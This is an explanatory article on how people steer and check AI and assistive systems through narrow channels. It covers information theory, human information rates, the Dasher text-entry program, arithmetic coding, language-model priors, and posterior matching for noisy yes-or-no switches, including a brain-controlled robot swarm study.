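# Steering and checking AI output through narrow channels

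## What is a narrow channel between a person and an AI system?

A channel is any path that carries information between a person and an AI system, in either direction. Its width is how much information it can carry, measured in bits per second or bits per decision. People often deal with AI systems through channels only a bit or two wide. For example, a paralysed person looks at one of four replies on a screen, and a computer speaks that reply aloud. A programmer glances at the command an AI agent is about to run and presses "approve". A driverless car stopped in traffic sends a remote worker camera images and a yes-or-no question about the road ahead, and the worker answers it.

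In such cases, the person's input can serve for steering or verification. Steering is input that changes what the system produces or does, such as the glance at a reply. Verification is the person's check of whether an output or action is correct and wanted, which is the purpose of the programmer's button. The remote worker does some of both, because the answer changes what the car does but is useful only if the worker has looked at the road.

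Verification also depends heavily on the channel from machine to person. Pressing "approve" sends at most one bit, however long the command is, but the reading that should come first may take minutes. Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, therefore treats the two directions separately. How fast people speak and type limits the flow from person to agent, and how fast they read, listen and look limits the flow back. Loosmore then divides the person's time on a task into specifying it, answering the agent's questions during the run, and reviewing the result. On this account, every task requires the agent to get some amount of information from the person, so whatever the instructions leave out must be supplied later, through answers to the agent's questions or corrections at the end. Dictation software should mostly shorten the specifying, and a better display should mostly shorten the review.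 These are predictions from a theoretical framework, and Loosmore has no measurements for them, but dividing the time this way is useful because it shows that a person who saves effort on steering may have to spend it on verification.

### Bits, entropy and capacity

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced the bit as a unit of information in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He took the word, short for "binary digit", from J. W. Tukey. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and N bits settle a choice among 2^N. The game of Twenty Questions works because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one thing among 2^20, or about a million.

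Real options are seldom equally likely. Entropy is the average uncertainty of a choice in bits, and so the most that an answer can convey. If option i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For four equally likely replies, each term is ¼ × 2 = ½, and the sum is 2 bits. If the system can already guess the answer fairly well, so that one reply has probability 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the entropy drops to 1.36 bits. If the most likely reply has probability 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.24 bits, although the person does the same visual work in all three cases.

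The same arithmetic applies to an approve-or-deny button. If a programmer approves 19 commands out of 20, each answer carries 0.29 bits on average. A denial carries 4.3 bits and an approval 0.07, so the one denial in 20 accounts for about three-quarters of the information.

Entropy is only a ceiling, though. A programmer who tossed a coin over each command would produce answers with a full bit of entropy, and those answers would be worthless as a check. What matters is how much the answer reveals about the thing in question, and the measure of that is mutual information:

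I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here X might be whether the command is safe, and Y the button that the programmer presses. H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. H(X) and H(X|Y) are equal for both the coin-tosser and a programmer who approves everything, so the mutual information is zero in both cases.

Channels to and from people are noisy as well. A tremor sets off a switch, or an eye tracker misreads a glance. Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information with an error rate as low as desired, and it equals the largest mutual information between what goes in and what comes out. Take a yes-or-no signal that comes out wrong with probability p, whichever answer the person meant. The output can have at most 1 bit of entropy, which it reaches when yes and no are equally common. Some of that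 entropy is mere noise, and the noise amounts to

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

What is left is the capacity, 1 − H(p) bits per signal.

Capacity falls quickly as errors increase. With 1% of signals wrong, it is 0.92 bits per signal. With 10% wrong, it is 0.53, so a switch that fails one time in ten loses nearly half its capacity, because the system has no way to identify the wrong signals. At 25% it is 0.19, and at 50% it is zero. A switch that is always wrong still carries a full bit, since the system can reverse every signal. Capacity is a limit for long series of signals under a good coding scheme, so a capacity of 0.53 bits does not mean that a single press gives 53% of an answer.

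### How fast people put out information

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a person can supply about 10 bits per second when not limited by a switch or eye tracker, based on a review of measurements spanning most of a century. Meister told the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter that the figure reflects how many binary decisions a person can make in a second.

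The standard example is a fast typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. That is 2 words a second, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when copying random characters. The calculation counts only differences that matter to the task, so it counts which key the typist presses but treats the difference between a 91-millisecond and a 92-millisecond keystroke as noise.

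Slow fingers don't seem to explain these low rates, because Zheng and Meister find similar ones when people take in information before they have to act on it. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfold inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, enough to identify one of roughly 2^65 arrangements, at 11.8 bits per second. The holder of a record for memorising a shuffled deck of cards took in 226 bits in under 13 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Rates are lower in choice-reaction experiments, the closest laboratory equivalent to picking a reply from a menu. In these experiments, people press the key that matches whichever of several lamps lights up, and their reaction time grows linearly with the number of bits in the choice, at a rate of about 5 bits per second.

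Ten bits per second is therefore a rough figure for people at their best, and Zheng and Meister trust many of their estimates only to within a factor of two. Ordinary people are slower. A study of 168,000 volunteers, described in The New York Times (2024), found an average typing speed of 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second by the same arithmetic.

The main published objection is that the figure leaves out the unconscious control of movement. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raised it in a 2025 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. As *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises their comment, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei had told The New York Times much the same, adding that the argument was "pretty airtight" for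 conscious tasks. Steering an AI system and checking its work are conscious tasks, so the objection has little bearing on them.

Conversational English carries about 13 bits per second, or 4 bits per word, when context is taken into account. Bergey and DeDeo (2024) estimated this in *From "um" to "yeah"* by using a language model to score how surprising each word in recorded conversations was, given up to 128 preceding tokens (a token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, often a short word or part of one). An earlier study of 17 languages estimated that speech carries 39 bits per second, almost four times Zheng and Meister's figure. Most of that gap comes from context, which makes words easier to predict. For example, "protein" is much less surprising after "fish, which provides healthy" than on its own. If people predict each other better than the model does, the true rate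 is below 13 bits per second, but it could be higher if listeners' attention wanders.

That result shows that all these numbers, including bits per second, depend on the predictor as well as the person. Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character has held up reasonably well. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a language model estimate of 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits, which at 3 to 4 characters per token is roughly 1 bit per character. But Shannon thought the figure levelled off after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that on web text the bits per character were still falling slowly after some 10,000. The same keystrokes therefore carry fewer bits to a better predictor with a longer memory.

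A brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands or text, might get around the limit. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that every existing estimate comes from people using their ordinary bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible. More electrodes would certainly pick up more signals, but these would include words the person considered and dropped, and movements they prepared and then cancelled. Someone would still have to select and confirm what counts as the message, and that step may be subject to the same limit.

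The channel back to the person is only a little wider. According to Zheng and Meister, a reader's eyes rest on each spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in 7 to 9 letters. That makes 28 to 45 characters per second, or 28 to 45 bits per second at one bit per character. This may be too high, since Xie and Alanwar cite a reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is about 20 characters per second at five characters a word.

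| Activity | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 51 words a minute | about 4 | calculated from The New York Times |
| Pressing the key for a lit lamp | about 5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Conversation, given its context | 13 | Bergey and DeDeo |
| Reading at 238 words a minute | about 20 | calculated from Xie and Alanwar |
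| Reading, from eye movements | 28–45 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speech, with little context counted | 39 | Zheng and Meister |

Language models have no such limit. Scheibner and colleagues report 4 to 5 characters per token, so a model outpaces the fastest reader in the table at about 10 tokens a second. Commercial models run well above that speed. Ten minutes of output at 100 tokens a second takes a user more than three hours to read. Several agents can also write at once, and the user still has to read their output one page at a time.

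### What a prior adds

Although people give input this slowly, a person can get a useful page of text out of an AI system with a single press because the system starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to what the person may want before they give any input. An output that has probability P under the prior takes about −log₂ P bits to select, so the more probable the right output is under the prior, the less information the person has to add.

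David MacKay's *Dasher* (2004) points out that a press on one of 64 keys can convey 6 bits, but English needs only about 1 bit per character, so a keyboard wastes five-sixths of what the typist could convey. Dasher, MacKay's text-entry program, recovers this capacity by making likely letters easier to select. Suppose a person wants to send a 200-character reply using a switch that delivers one reliable bit per second. Spelling it out with all 64 characters treated as equally likely takes 1,200 bits, or 20 minutes. With a prior over English text, it takes about 200 bits, or a little over three minutes. If the system uses the conversation so far to write four complete replies and one of them is right, selecting it takes 2 bits, or two seconds.

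People communicate with each other through narrow channels all the time. Jiang notes that a short sentence can convey a great deal because the speaker only has to refer to background that the listener already shares. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed user who directs a robot with the words "Siri: sip beer" and leaves the arm movements to the machine.

A prior reduces the number of bits needed to select likely outputs by increasing the number needed for unlikely ones. A sentence to which the system assigns a very low probability may take more bits to select than it would take to spell out with no prior. A menu of four replies assigns zero probability to everything else, so a person who wants to give a fifth reply can't do so with any number of presses.

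The arithmetic also leaves a large remainder. The reply contained about 200 bits and the person supplied 2, so how much of the result did the person determine? Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a direct measure. Let x be the person's input and y the output. The information in the output is I(y) = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model would have generated it with no input from the person. Once the input is known, I(y|x) = −log p(y|x) remains. The difference is the part that the input accounts for, and the human contribution is that part as a share of the whole:

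φ = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

To test the measure, the researchers had language models write abstracts, news stories and poems from different amounts of human input: a complete text to polish, a summary of it, or only a title or subject. The score fell as the input shrank. Three human annotators also judged which example in each of 1,500 pairs had more human contribution, and their judgments agreed with the measure in 96% of the data. However, the researchers had left out pairs with close scores, so the result is little evidence of how well the measure handles hard cases.

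The formula's numerator can never exceed the information in the person's input, so in the menu example, picking one of four equally likely replies accounts for at most 2 of the 200 bits, or 1%. That percentage is a fair measure of who wrote the words but a poor measure of who made the decision, because bits measure the number of alternatives, not their consequences. If two of the four replies accept an operation and two refuse it, one of the person's 2 bits determines whether the surgeon operates.

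## How does a zooming interface turn small movements into text?

Dasher, MacKay's text-entry program, lets people write by steering instead of typing. The user points at a column of letters, the display zooms in on that point, and further letters appear inside the first ones. MacKay had the idea in 1997, while talking with a colleague about how to write with a device the size of a single button, or with the eyes alone. He then developed it with David Ward at the University of Cambridge.

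### All possible texts on one shelf

*The longer explanation*, by Ace Centre, the British charity that now maintains Dasher, compares the program to a library that holds every possible book in alphabetical order on a single shelf. To write "all good things", a writer goes to the books that begin with "a", then to those that begin with "al", and so on. By looking ever more closely at the shelf, the writer eventually finds the book that contains exactly the wanted text.

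Almost all the books in such a library are gibberish. If every book took up the same space, ordinary English would be no easier to reach than "aaaaaaaaaaaa". Dasher therefore gives each book shelf space in proportion to the probability of its text.

The shelf runs down the right side of the screen. Each letter has a box whose height is proportional to its probability, and each box contains smaller boxes for the letters that could come next. The pointer's vertical position selects the part of the shelf to enlarge, and its horizontal position sets the zoom speed. When a box crosses the middle of the screen, Dasher writes its letter. Pointing to the left of the middle zooms back out and erases the most recent text.

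One of MacKay's screenshots shows a user starting to write "hello". Inside the box for "h", the letters a, e, i, o, u and y take up most of the space, and the words "had" and "have" are already visible, so one gesture can take the user through several letters. The user can correct an inaccurate gesture with the next one.

The probabilities come from a simple language model called prediction by partial match, which counts how often each character has followed the few characters before it. MacKay's Inference Group points out that the model keeps counting as the user writes, so a new word becomes easier to write after its first use.

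### Arithmetic coding in reverse

MacKay took the design from arithmetic coding, a data compression method that turns a whole text into one number between 0 and 1. The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the letters in alphabetical order, giving each a piece as wide as its probability. It keeps the piece for the first letter of the text, divides that piece in the same way for the second letter, and continues to the end. Each letter multiplies the width of the interval by its probability, so the final width is P, the probability of the whole text.

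The word "the" makes a short example. In the table of English letter frequencies that Murray (2010), in *Compressing streams*, gives to students at the University of Edinburgh, the letters from a to s make up 66.02% of text and t makes up 7.06%. The piece for t therefore runs from 0.6602 to 0.7308. The next two steps divide it further:

| Letter | Probability | Interval | Width | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
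| t | 0.0706 | 0.6602 to 0.7308 | 0.0706 | 3.8 |
| h | 0.0313 | 0.67764 to 0.67985 | 0.00221 | 8.8 |
| e | 0.0913 | 0.67791 to 0.67812 | 0.000202 | 12.3 |

The last width is the product of the three probabilities, and the cost of the word follows from it:

−log₂ P = −log₂(0.0706 × 0.0313 × 0.0913) ≈ 12.3 bits

To store the word, a computer needs only enough binary digits to identify a number inside the last interval. Each digit halves the remaining range, so an interval of width P takes about −log₂ P digits. Thirteen digits are enough for "the", because every number that begins 0.1010110110010 in binary lies inside its interval. According to Murray, the general limit is fewer than −log₂ P + 2 bits, with the two extra bits added only once for the whole file, however long it is.

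Decompression starts from the number and finds the letters whose intervals contain it. Dasher does the same with a number that comes from a person. MacKay told Joyce (2003), in *Dashing along*, that gestures already amount to real numbers, so an "inverse arithmetic coder" could turn them into text. Pointing at a place on the shelf picks a number between 0 and 1, and zooming in adds digits to it, one bit for each doubling of the magnification. The box for "the" starts at 0.000202 of the shelf's height, so the user must enlarge it by a factor of about 5,000 to fill the screen, which takes 12.3 doublings.

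Letter frequencies alone make a poor model. With them, "hte" takes as many bits as "the", because multiplying the letter probabilities gives the same product in any order. Suppose a model also uses context, and gives h a probability of 0.4 after "t" and e a probability of 0.6 after "th". The number of bits for "the" then drops to 5.9. If t has a probability of 0.01 after "h", and e has 0.1 after "ht", the number for "hte" rises to 15. Joyce, who often makes this typing error, found it hard to make in Dasher because the box for "h" has so little room for "ht".

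Context also makes some letters so predictable that specifying them takes almost no information. Murray's students guessed a headline, "kids make nutritious snacks", one character at a time. They needed 16 guesses for the first letter of "snacks" and 7 for the second, but they got the last four letters right on the first try. In total, they guessed 15 of the 27 characters on the first try. A code that handles each letter separately must use at least one bit per letter, and so must a keyboard, because every letter needs a press. Arithmetic coding can use a small fraction of a bit for a predictable letter, and in Dasher the user can select several such letters with a single movement.

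### What surprising text costs

The formula applies to a whole message as well as to a word. A reply with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the model takes about 10 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 30. Practised users of an eye tracker can manage 2.5 bits per second, so they need about 4 seconds of steering for the first reply and 12 for the second. The second therefore takes only three times as long, although it is a million times less likely.

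Dasher also lets the user write surprising text, which is its great advantage over a menu of four replies. The box for an improbable letter may be too small to see at first, but it is always there, and a user who knows the alphabet can steer to where it must be. Writing such a letter takes more effort than the extra bits alone would suggest, since the user has to aim at a box they can't see and wait for it to grow.

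How much a person pays depends on how well the model fits that person. Suppose that someone answers "no" to half of all questions, while the model gives "no" a probability of 0.1 and "yes" 0.9. Each "no" then takes 3.3 bits and each "yes" 0.15. The average is 1.74 bits, for a choice that would take 1 bit with a well-matched model. The general formula for the average excess, which Murray introduces as relative entropy, is

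Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often the person really chooses option i and qᵢ is the probability in the model. People with unusual things to say, or unusual ways of saying them, pay this excess on everything they write until the model has adapted to them. In the example, the whole burden falls on the refusals.

### Mouse, eyes, breath and buttons

Dasher needs only a signal that can pick out a place on the shelf, so people can steer it with many parts of the body. People with some use of their hands can use a mouse or a touchscreen. A head mouse uses a small camera to follow a reflective dot on the user's head. For severely paralysed people, an eye tracker moves the pointer to wherever they look.

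The breath version replaces the pointer with a belt that measures lung volume. Breathing in and out gives only one dimension of control, which leaves no separate way to set the speed or direction of the zoom. MacKay therefore made very high and very low readings zoom out, and everything in between zoom in. An expert could write English at 15 words per minute by breath alone, according to *Efficient Communication by Breathing* (Shorrock, Ball and MacKay, 2005).

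Buttons are harder, because a press seems to carry so little. MacKay (2006), in *Dasher Special Needs Guide*, lists three things about a press that can convey information: when it happens, how long it lasts, and which button it is. Ace Centre's *Modes* describes what Dasher makes of each:

- With two buttons, one steps through the regions of the shelf and the other selects a region to enlarge. The user can take any amount of time, which suits people who can't make a movement at an exact moment.
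- With one button and no timing, a short press does the stepping and a long press does the selecting.
- With one button and good timing, a pointer drifts down the screen and the user presses when it is beside the right place. A setting corrects for people who are habitually late, typically by about 100 milliseconds.

A well-timed press can carry several bits. If the pointer takes four seconds to cross the shelf and the user can reliably hit a quarter-second window, there are 16 places to choose from, and each press conveys 4 bits. Dasher's original model needs about 2 bits per character, so each press writes about two characters. *Modelling Noise-Resilient Single-Switch Scanning Systems* (2017) ranks Dasher among the best single-switch methods in theory because a click rarely stands for only one character.

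### How fast people write with it

MacKay reported that novices wrote 25 words per minute with a mouse after an hour of practice, and experts 35. With an eye tracker, novices reached about 15 and experts 25. MacKay's group later reported 39 with a mouse and 29 by gaze for experienced users. Even these speeds are below the average typist's, and MacKay advised people who type with ten fingers to keep their keyboards.

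The early evidence for gaze was thin. In *Hands-free Text Entry using Inverse Arithmetic Coding* (2002), Ward and MacKay had two novices and two experts take dictation with Dasher, while two expert typists used an on-screen keyboard with the same eye tracker. After an hour, Dasher users wrote up to 25 words per minute and keyboard users wrote 15.

Rough, Vertanen and Kristensson (2014), in *An Evaluation of Dasher with a High-Performance Language Model*, criticized this test and its successors. The two experts were Ward and MacKay, and the two novices, who had reached roughly 12 and 14 words per minute, were not compared with novice keyboard users. In a later study, 12 Finnish participants averaged 17.3 words per minute after 150 minutes. That study had no comparison method either, and its language model was trained on a novel. A third study had three participants, including Dasher's inventor.

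Rough and colleagues therefore compared Dasher with eye-typing, in which the user looks at a key on the screen until it activates. They recruited students who had never written with an eye tracker and had them copy memorable sentences from real mobile emails. In the first experiment, nine students used each method for nine 10-minute sessions over five days. A key activated after one second of steady gaze, and Dasher adjusted its zooming speed to the user's skill.

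A one-second wait limits eye-typing to 12 words per minute even for someone whose eyes move instantly. So the second experiment, with 12 new participants and sessions of 15 minutes, let people shorten the wait after the fifth session, and let them set Dasher's speed. The results were similar:

| | Dasher, first session | Dasher, last session | Eye-typing, first session | Eye-typing, last session |
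|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: words per minute | 6.6 | 12.4 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Experiment 1: characters wrong | 9.9% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 2.2% |
| Experiment 2: words per minute | 8.2 | 14.2 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Experiment 2: characters wrong | 3.7% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.0% |

In the first experiment, participants wrote 12.6 words per minute with Dasher and 6.0 with eye-typing, according to the paper's abstract. By the end of each experiment, Dasher was about twice as fast, a statistically significant difference. The two methods did not differ significantly in errors. Participants in the first experiment found Dasher less frustrating from the start, and by the last session they also rated it lower for physical demand, mental demand and effort. Ratings for time pressure, performance and overall load did not differ significantly. Several participants compared Dasher to a game. The second experiment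 found no significant difference in how much concentration the two methods required.

Individuals varied a good deal, and some reached 17 to 20 words per minute. One never raised the zoom speed above 2.65 bits per second despite making few errors, while another went past 6 bits per second and still wrote more slowly than average.

This is the best evidence that Dasher beats plain eye-typing, but it probably overstates the advantage over a good modern keyboard. Rough and colleagues describe letter keys, a space bar and a backspace key, and mention no word prediction. In simulations, word prediction can save a perfect user about 60% of keystrokes. Real users gain less because they must stop and look for the word they want. Ward and MacKay's keyboard users had word completion and were still slower than the Dasher experts. Rough and colleagues' participants were also students, and people who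 depend on gaze to communicate may tire sooner or have less control over their eyes.

### Choosing and checking at the same time

Steering and checking text are usually separate tasks. Ward and MacKay's keyboard users complained that they had to look away from the keys to tell whether they had made an error in the current word, and that at every letter they had to decide whether to check the list of suggested words, which might not contain the right one. Dasher shows the last few characters next to the most likely next ones, where the user is already looking. Users read the text as they choose it, so there is no separate step for accepting a prediction.

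The check is also easy because the writer already knows what the text should be. A Dasher user only has to notice that "hte" should be "the", while a programmer reading an AI agent's command has to work out whether it is right.

It is less clear whether this arrangement helps users catch more errors. Ward and MacKay reported that Dasher was more accurate than the keyboard, but the larger experiments by Rough and colleagues found no significant difference, and their participants did not rate errors as significantly easier to spot in Dasher. Errors can also be slow to correct in Dasher, which reduces the benefit of seeing them at once. Some participants in those experiments found it hard to go back a level after entering a letter, or to see where "back" was. In *Predictive Tree-based Virtual Keyboard for Improved Gaze Typing*, Etikikota and Meena (2024) found that deleting a letter with a mouse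 took 4.2 to 4.5 seconds in Dasher and 1.4 seconds on their own keyboard, which has a delete button.

### What a modern language model changes

Dasher's standard English model was trained on only 55,000 words. Rough and colleagues replaced it with one trained on 94 million sentences from Twitter, and compared the two by perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next character as a number of equally likely choices. On the emails, the standard model scored 4.6 while adapting to the text, and the new one scored 4.2, or about 2.1 bits per character. Participants wrote 14.2 words per minute, so they were supplying about 2.5 bits per second. With a model that needed 1 bit per character, the same steering would produce about twice as much text. *Modelling Noise-Resilient Single-Switch Scanning Systems* likewise estimated that a better model could bring up to a twofold gain.

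Large language models get close to that figure. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, Gaines and Vertanen (2025) tested several on text like that written with communication aids, which are devices or programs that help people produce messages when they cannot easily speak or type. Averaged over five test sets, a small adapted language model reached 1.08 bits per character (a perplexity of 2.11), compared with 1.34 bits (2.54) for an older model built for the purpose. That reduction allows up to 25% more text from the same steering. On talks that one Dasher user had written, the reduction was larger, from 1.53 bits to 1.16, and came from the language model without adaptation. Training it further on everyday conversation made it slightly worse at this more complex prose.

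Larger models added little; one with 20 times as many parameters saved only another 0.07 bits per character on development text. All the models had only the sentence in progress as context, so a model that also had the preceding conversation might do better. These savings were calculated on stored text, and nobody has yet shown that people write faster in Dasher with such a model.

Most language models predict whole tokens instead of single letters, so getting letter probabilities from them takes some work. After "yeste", adding up the probabilities of the possible next tokens that start with r gives r a probability of 0.0047, because words in the training data were rarely broken off at that point. Gaines and Vertanen instead remove the unfinished word, have the model generate it again from the beginning, and keep the versions that match what the user has written. This raises the probability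 of r to 0.9999. In Dasher, the box for r then fills the available space instead of being nearly invisible.

The newer model is much slower, taking about 78 milliseconds per prediction on a powerful graphics processor, against 0.1 milliseconds for the older one. That delay is acceptable for a keyboard, but Dasher must also show what could follow each possible next letter. With 27 characters, two levels of boxes require 28 predictions, which would take more than two seconds if made one after another. A model that works directly on characters took 12 milliseconds per prediction, with a perplexity of 2.21, and may be a better compromise for Dasher.

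A prior can also come from another channel, such as speech. In *Speech Dasher* (Vertanen and MacKay, 2010), users first spoke their sentence and then steered through the speech recogniser's guesses. Expert users wrote at 40 words per minute even though the recogniser got 22% of words wrong, and they could spell out any word it had missed.

No language model reduces the amount of reading, however. In a talk on Dasher, Hanna Wallach listed its demand on visual attention as the program's main defect, and added that every predictive system has it. Better prediction makes reading a larger share of the work, because less surprising text takes less time to select but the reading time still depends on the text's length. For example, a 40-character phrase with a probability of one in four takes 2 bits to select, which is less than a second of steering at 2.5 bits per second, but it takes two seconds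 to read at 20 characters per second. As prediction improves, a user in a hurry has more reason to accept a plausible phrase without reading it fully.

### Why few people use Dasher

Wallach describes Paul, a 23-year-old with cerebral palsy, who found Dasher about four times faster than an on-screen keyboard and wrote his final thesis with it. But Ace Centre's *About Dasher* acknowledges that many see the program as hard to use, with many settings to learn, and that only people who could understand its inner workings have taken it up. Companies that make communication aids wanted to build Dasher into their products, but its open-source licence made that difficult. When Ace Centre began collecting details of current users, its list had ten entries, though this was an appeal for information and not a census.

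Part of the problem is that beginners are slow with Dasher, and someone choosing a communication aid may well judge it on the first few minutes. Etikikota and Meena gave Dasher to 16 people who had never used it. They wrote 9 to 10 letters per minute with a mouse and 5 to 7 by gaze, compared with about 16 by gaze on the researchers' keyboard. The test put Dasher at a disadvantage, because the researchers fixed its speed at a low setting and the sentences were only 16 characters long. The students in the 2014 experiments needed an hour of practice to reach 12 words per minute.

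Ace Centre's *Dasher v6* announces a complete rewrite of Dasher, with a more efficient language model and a design that other developers can build on more easily. The charity calls the new version an early prototype, which people can try in a web browser.

A rewrite of Dasher won't remove all its limits. Dasher needs its options in a strict order so that users can find boxes too small to see. *A Performance Evaluation of Nomon* (2022), a study of a rival interface, notes that this makes Dasher less suitable for anything but text, and reports no known further user studies of the one-button version. Dasher also depends on good eyesight. A two-button audio version exists, but as of 2017 it was untested and could not handle a switch that sometimes fails.

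## How can a person steer with one unreliable yes-or-no signal?

Suppose a person wants one of 1,000 options and can only answer yes or no, through a switch or brain signal that is wrong 10% of the time. The options have a known order, like the words in a dictionary. If every answer were right, the computer could ask whether the target is in the second half of the list, discard the half that doesn't contain it, and repeat. Ten questions would be enough, because 2^10 is 1,024.

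This plain halving usually fails when answers can be wrong. A single wrong answer discards the half that contains the target, and no later answer can recover it. All ten answers must be right, which has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%.

If the computer asks each question three times and goes with the majority, the success rate rises to 75%, but the user may have to give up to 30 answers. Asking five times raises the rate to 92% but takes up to 50 answers. An undo command doesn't solve the problem, because it has to go through the same unreliable switch. *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices* (Williamson, Quek and colleagues, 2020) describes "correction cascades", in which attempts to undo errors cause further errors.

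### Posterior matching

Posterior matching is a method of choosing each question so that the answer, given all earlier answers, is as informative as possible. The computer never discards an option. It keeps a probability for each one and repeats three steps:

1. Find the median, the point in the list with half the probability on either side.
2. Ask whether the target comes after that point.
3. Multiply the probability of every option on the side the answer favours by 0.9, and of every other option by 0.1. Then divide them all by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This is Bayes' rule.

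The search ends when one option reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%.

Say the target is option 550. Every option starts with a probability of 0.1%, so the first question is whether the target comes after option 500. The person answers yes, which raises each option in the second half to 0.18% and lowers each one in the first half to 0.02%. The median is now option 722, so the second question is whether the target comes after that, and the person correctly answers no. That moves the median to 599. The person means to answer no again, but the switch misfires and the computer receives a yes.

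| Options | Start | "After 500?" Yes | "After 722?" No | "After 599?" Yes (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 50% | 10% | 18% | 4% |
| 501–599 | 10% | 18% | 32% | 6% |
| 600–722 | 12% | 22% | 40% | 72% |
| 723–1000 | 28% | 50% | 10% | 18% |

Plain halving would have eliminated option 550 at this point. Here, options 1 to 599 still have a combined probability of 10%, and each correct answer multiplies that by about 1.8. Three correct answers raise it to 18%, 33% and then 59%, which puts the median back below 600. The error adds a few questions, but the person doesn't have to notice or correct it.

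The median makes the best question because its answer is the hardest to predict. Asking "Is it option 1?" would yield only about 0.01 bits even with a perfect switch, since the answer is almost certainly no. A question at the median makes yes and no equally likely, so the answer carries the full capacity of the channel, which is 0.531 bits at a 10% error rate. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely options takes log₂ 1000 = 9.97 bits. The ideal cost is therefore

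9.97 / 0.531 ≈ 19 answers

or about twice as many as with a perfect switch. A good prior lowers the cost in proportion. If the computer can already predict the person's choice well enough to reduce the entropy to 5 bits, the ideal is about 9 answers.

### What the theory guarantees

Nineteen answers is the ideal average for long searches, but a person who stopped every search after nineteen would often get the wrong option. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that a method that may fail with probability δ needs, on average, at least (1 − δ) times the ideal number of answers, apart from a correction that becomes negligible for long lists.

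Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, prove that a search among n options can succeed with any chosen probability using the ideal number of answers plus terms that grow more slowly than log₂ n. They also point out flaws in an earlier proof, including that it treated the answers to a group of questions as independent, although the questions in the group depended on earlier answers.

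For a variant in which the person can also signal that the current guess is right, Dereniowski and colleagues give an explicit limit on the average number of answers:

(H + log₂(1/δ) + 1) / capacity

H is the entropy of the choice. In the example, this comes to 29 answers for 95% reliability. Doubling that to 58 cuts the failure rate from 5% to one in a million. Williamson and colleagues suggest that a 4% error rate is good enough to match an ordinary mouse, but that a brain-controlled artificial arm pouring boiling water may need an error rate of one in a million.

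The idea of asking about the median comes from a scheme that Horstein devised in the 1960s for sending messages over a noisy line. As *Optimal Feedback Communication via Posterior Matching* (Shayevitz and Feder, 2009) describes it, the message is a point between 0 and 1, like a text on Dasher's shelf. The sender can see what the receiver has received so far, and signals only whether the point lies to the left or right of the receiver's current median. Such feedback can't raise the capacity of a channel whose errors are independent, but with it the sender no longer needs a complicated error-correcting code, which nobody could work out in their head while operating a switch.

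For decades, researchers believed that Horstein's scheme reached capacity but could prove it only for certain error rates. Shayevitz and Feder proved it for all error rates, as a special case of a theory that covers many other kinds of channel. The general method can fail on some of these channels. Mesa, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Construction and Analysis of Posterior Matching in Arbitrary Dimensions via Optimal Transport*, found that it is "all or nothing": on a given channel, it can either reach any rate below capacity or send nothing reliably. On the yes-or-no channel with independent errors, it can reach any rate below capacity.

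These guarantees hold only if the errors are independent and the computer knows roughly how common they are. The person must also see each question correctly, keep the same target throughout, know where it lies in the order, and apply that order consistently.

People can meet these conditions well enough for the method to work. Williamson and colleagues used Horstein's scheme to build a zooming interface for a two-state button with an error rate between 5% and 35%. They found that range for brain-computer interfaces that don't require surgery. Their participants reached 50–70% of the theoretical optimum. At that efficiency, the search through 1,000 options would take about 27 to 38 answers instead of 19.

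### Steering a robot swarm

Canal, Diaz-Mercado and colleagues used posterior matching to arrange ten small robots into a chosen shape (*A Low-complexity Brain-computer Interface for High-complexity Robot Swarm Control*, 2022). The operator's only input was an imagined movement of the left or right hand, which a computer detected through electrodes on the scalp.

The researchers made a dictionary of 60 formations, covering five horizontal positions, two vertical positions, three shapes (triangle, square and pentagon) and two sizes. Formations are sorted by these four properties in that order, just as words are sorted by their letters. Those further left come first, and among formations with the same horizontal position, lower ones come first. The operator looks at the robots' current formation, finds the first property that differs from the target, and imagines moving the left hand if the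 target comes earlier or the right hand if it comes later. The robots then move to the new median formation. A single input can thus change all four properties, although the operator only has to judge one.

To test whether people could learn this order, the researchers asked 150 online participants which of two shapes came first. Participants answered through an ordinary point-and-click interface, with a reminder of the rules on the screen. The median participant got 99.3% of 144 pairs right, and the mean was 95.8%. Pairs that differed only in a later property were no harder. However, several participants scored below 50% on vertical position, which suggests that they had learned that rule backwards. Learning a rule backwards is worse than an occasional slip, because it sends the search the wrong way whenever that property decides the answer.

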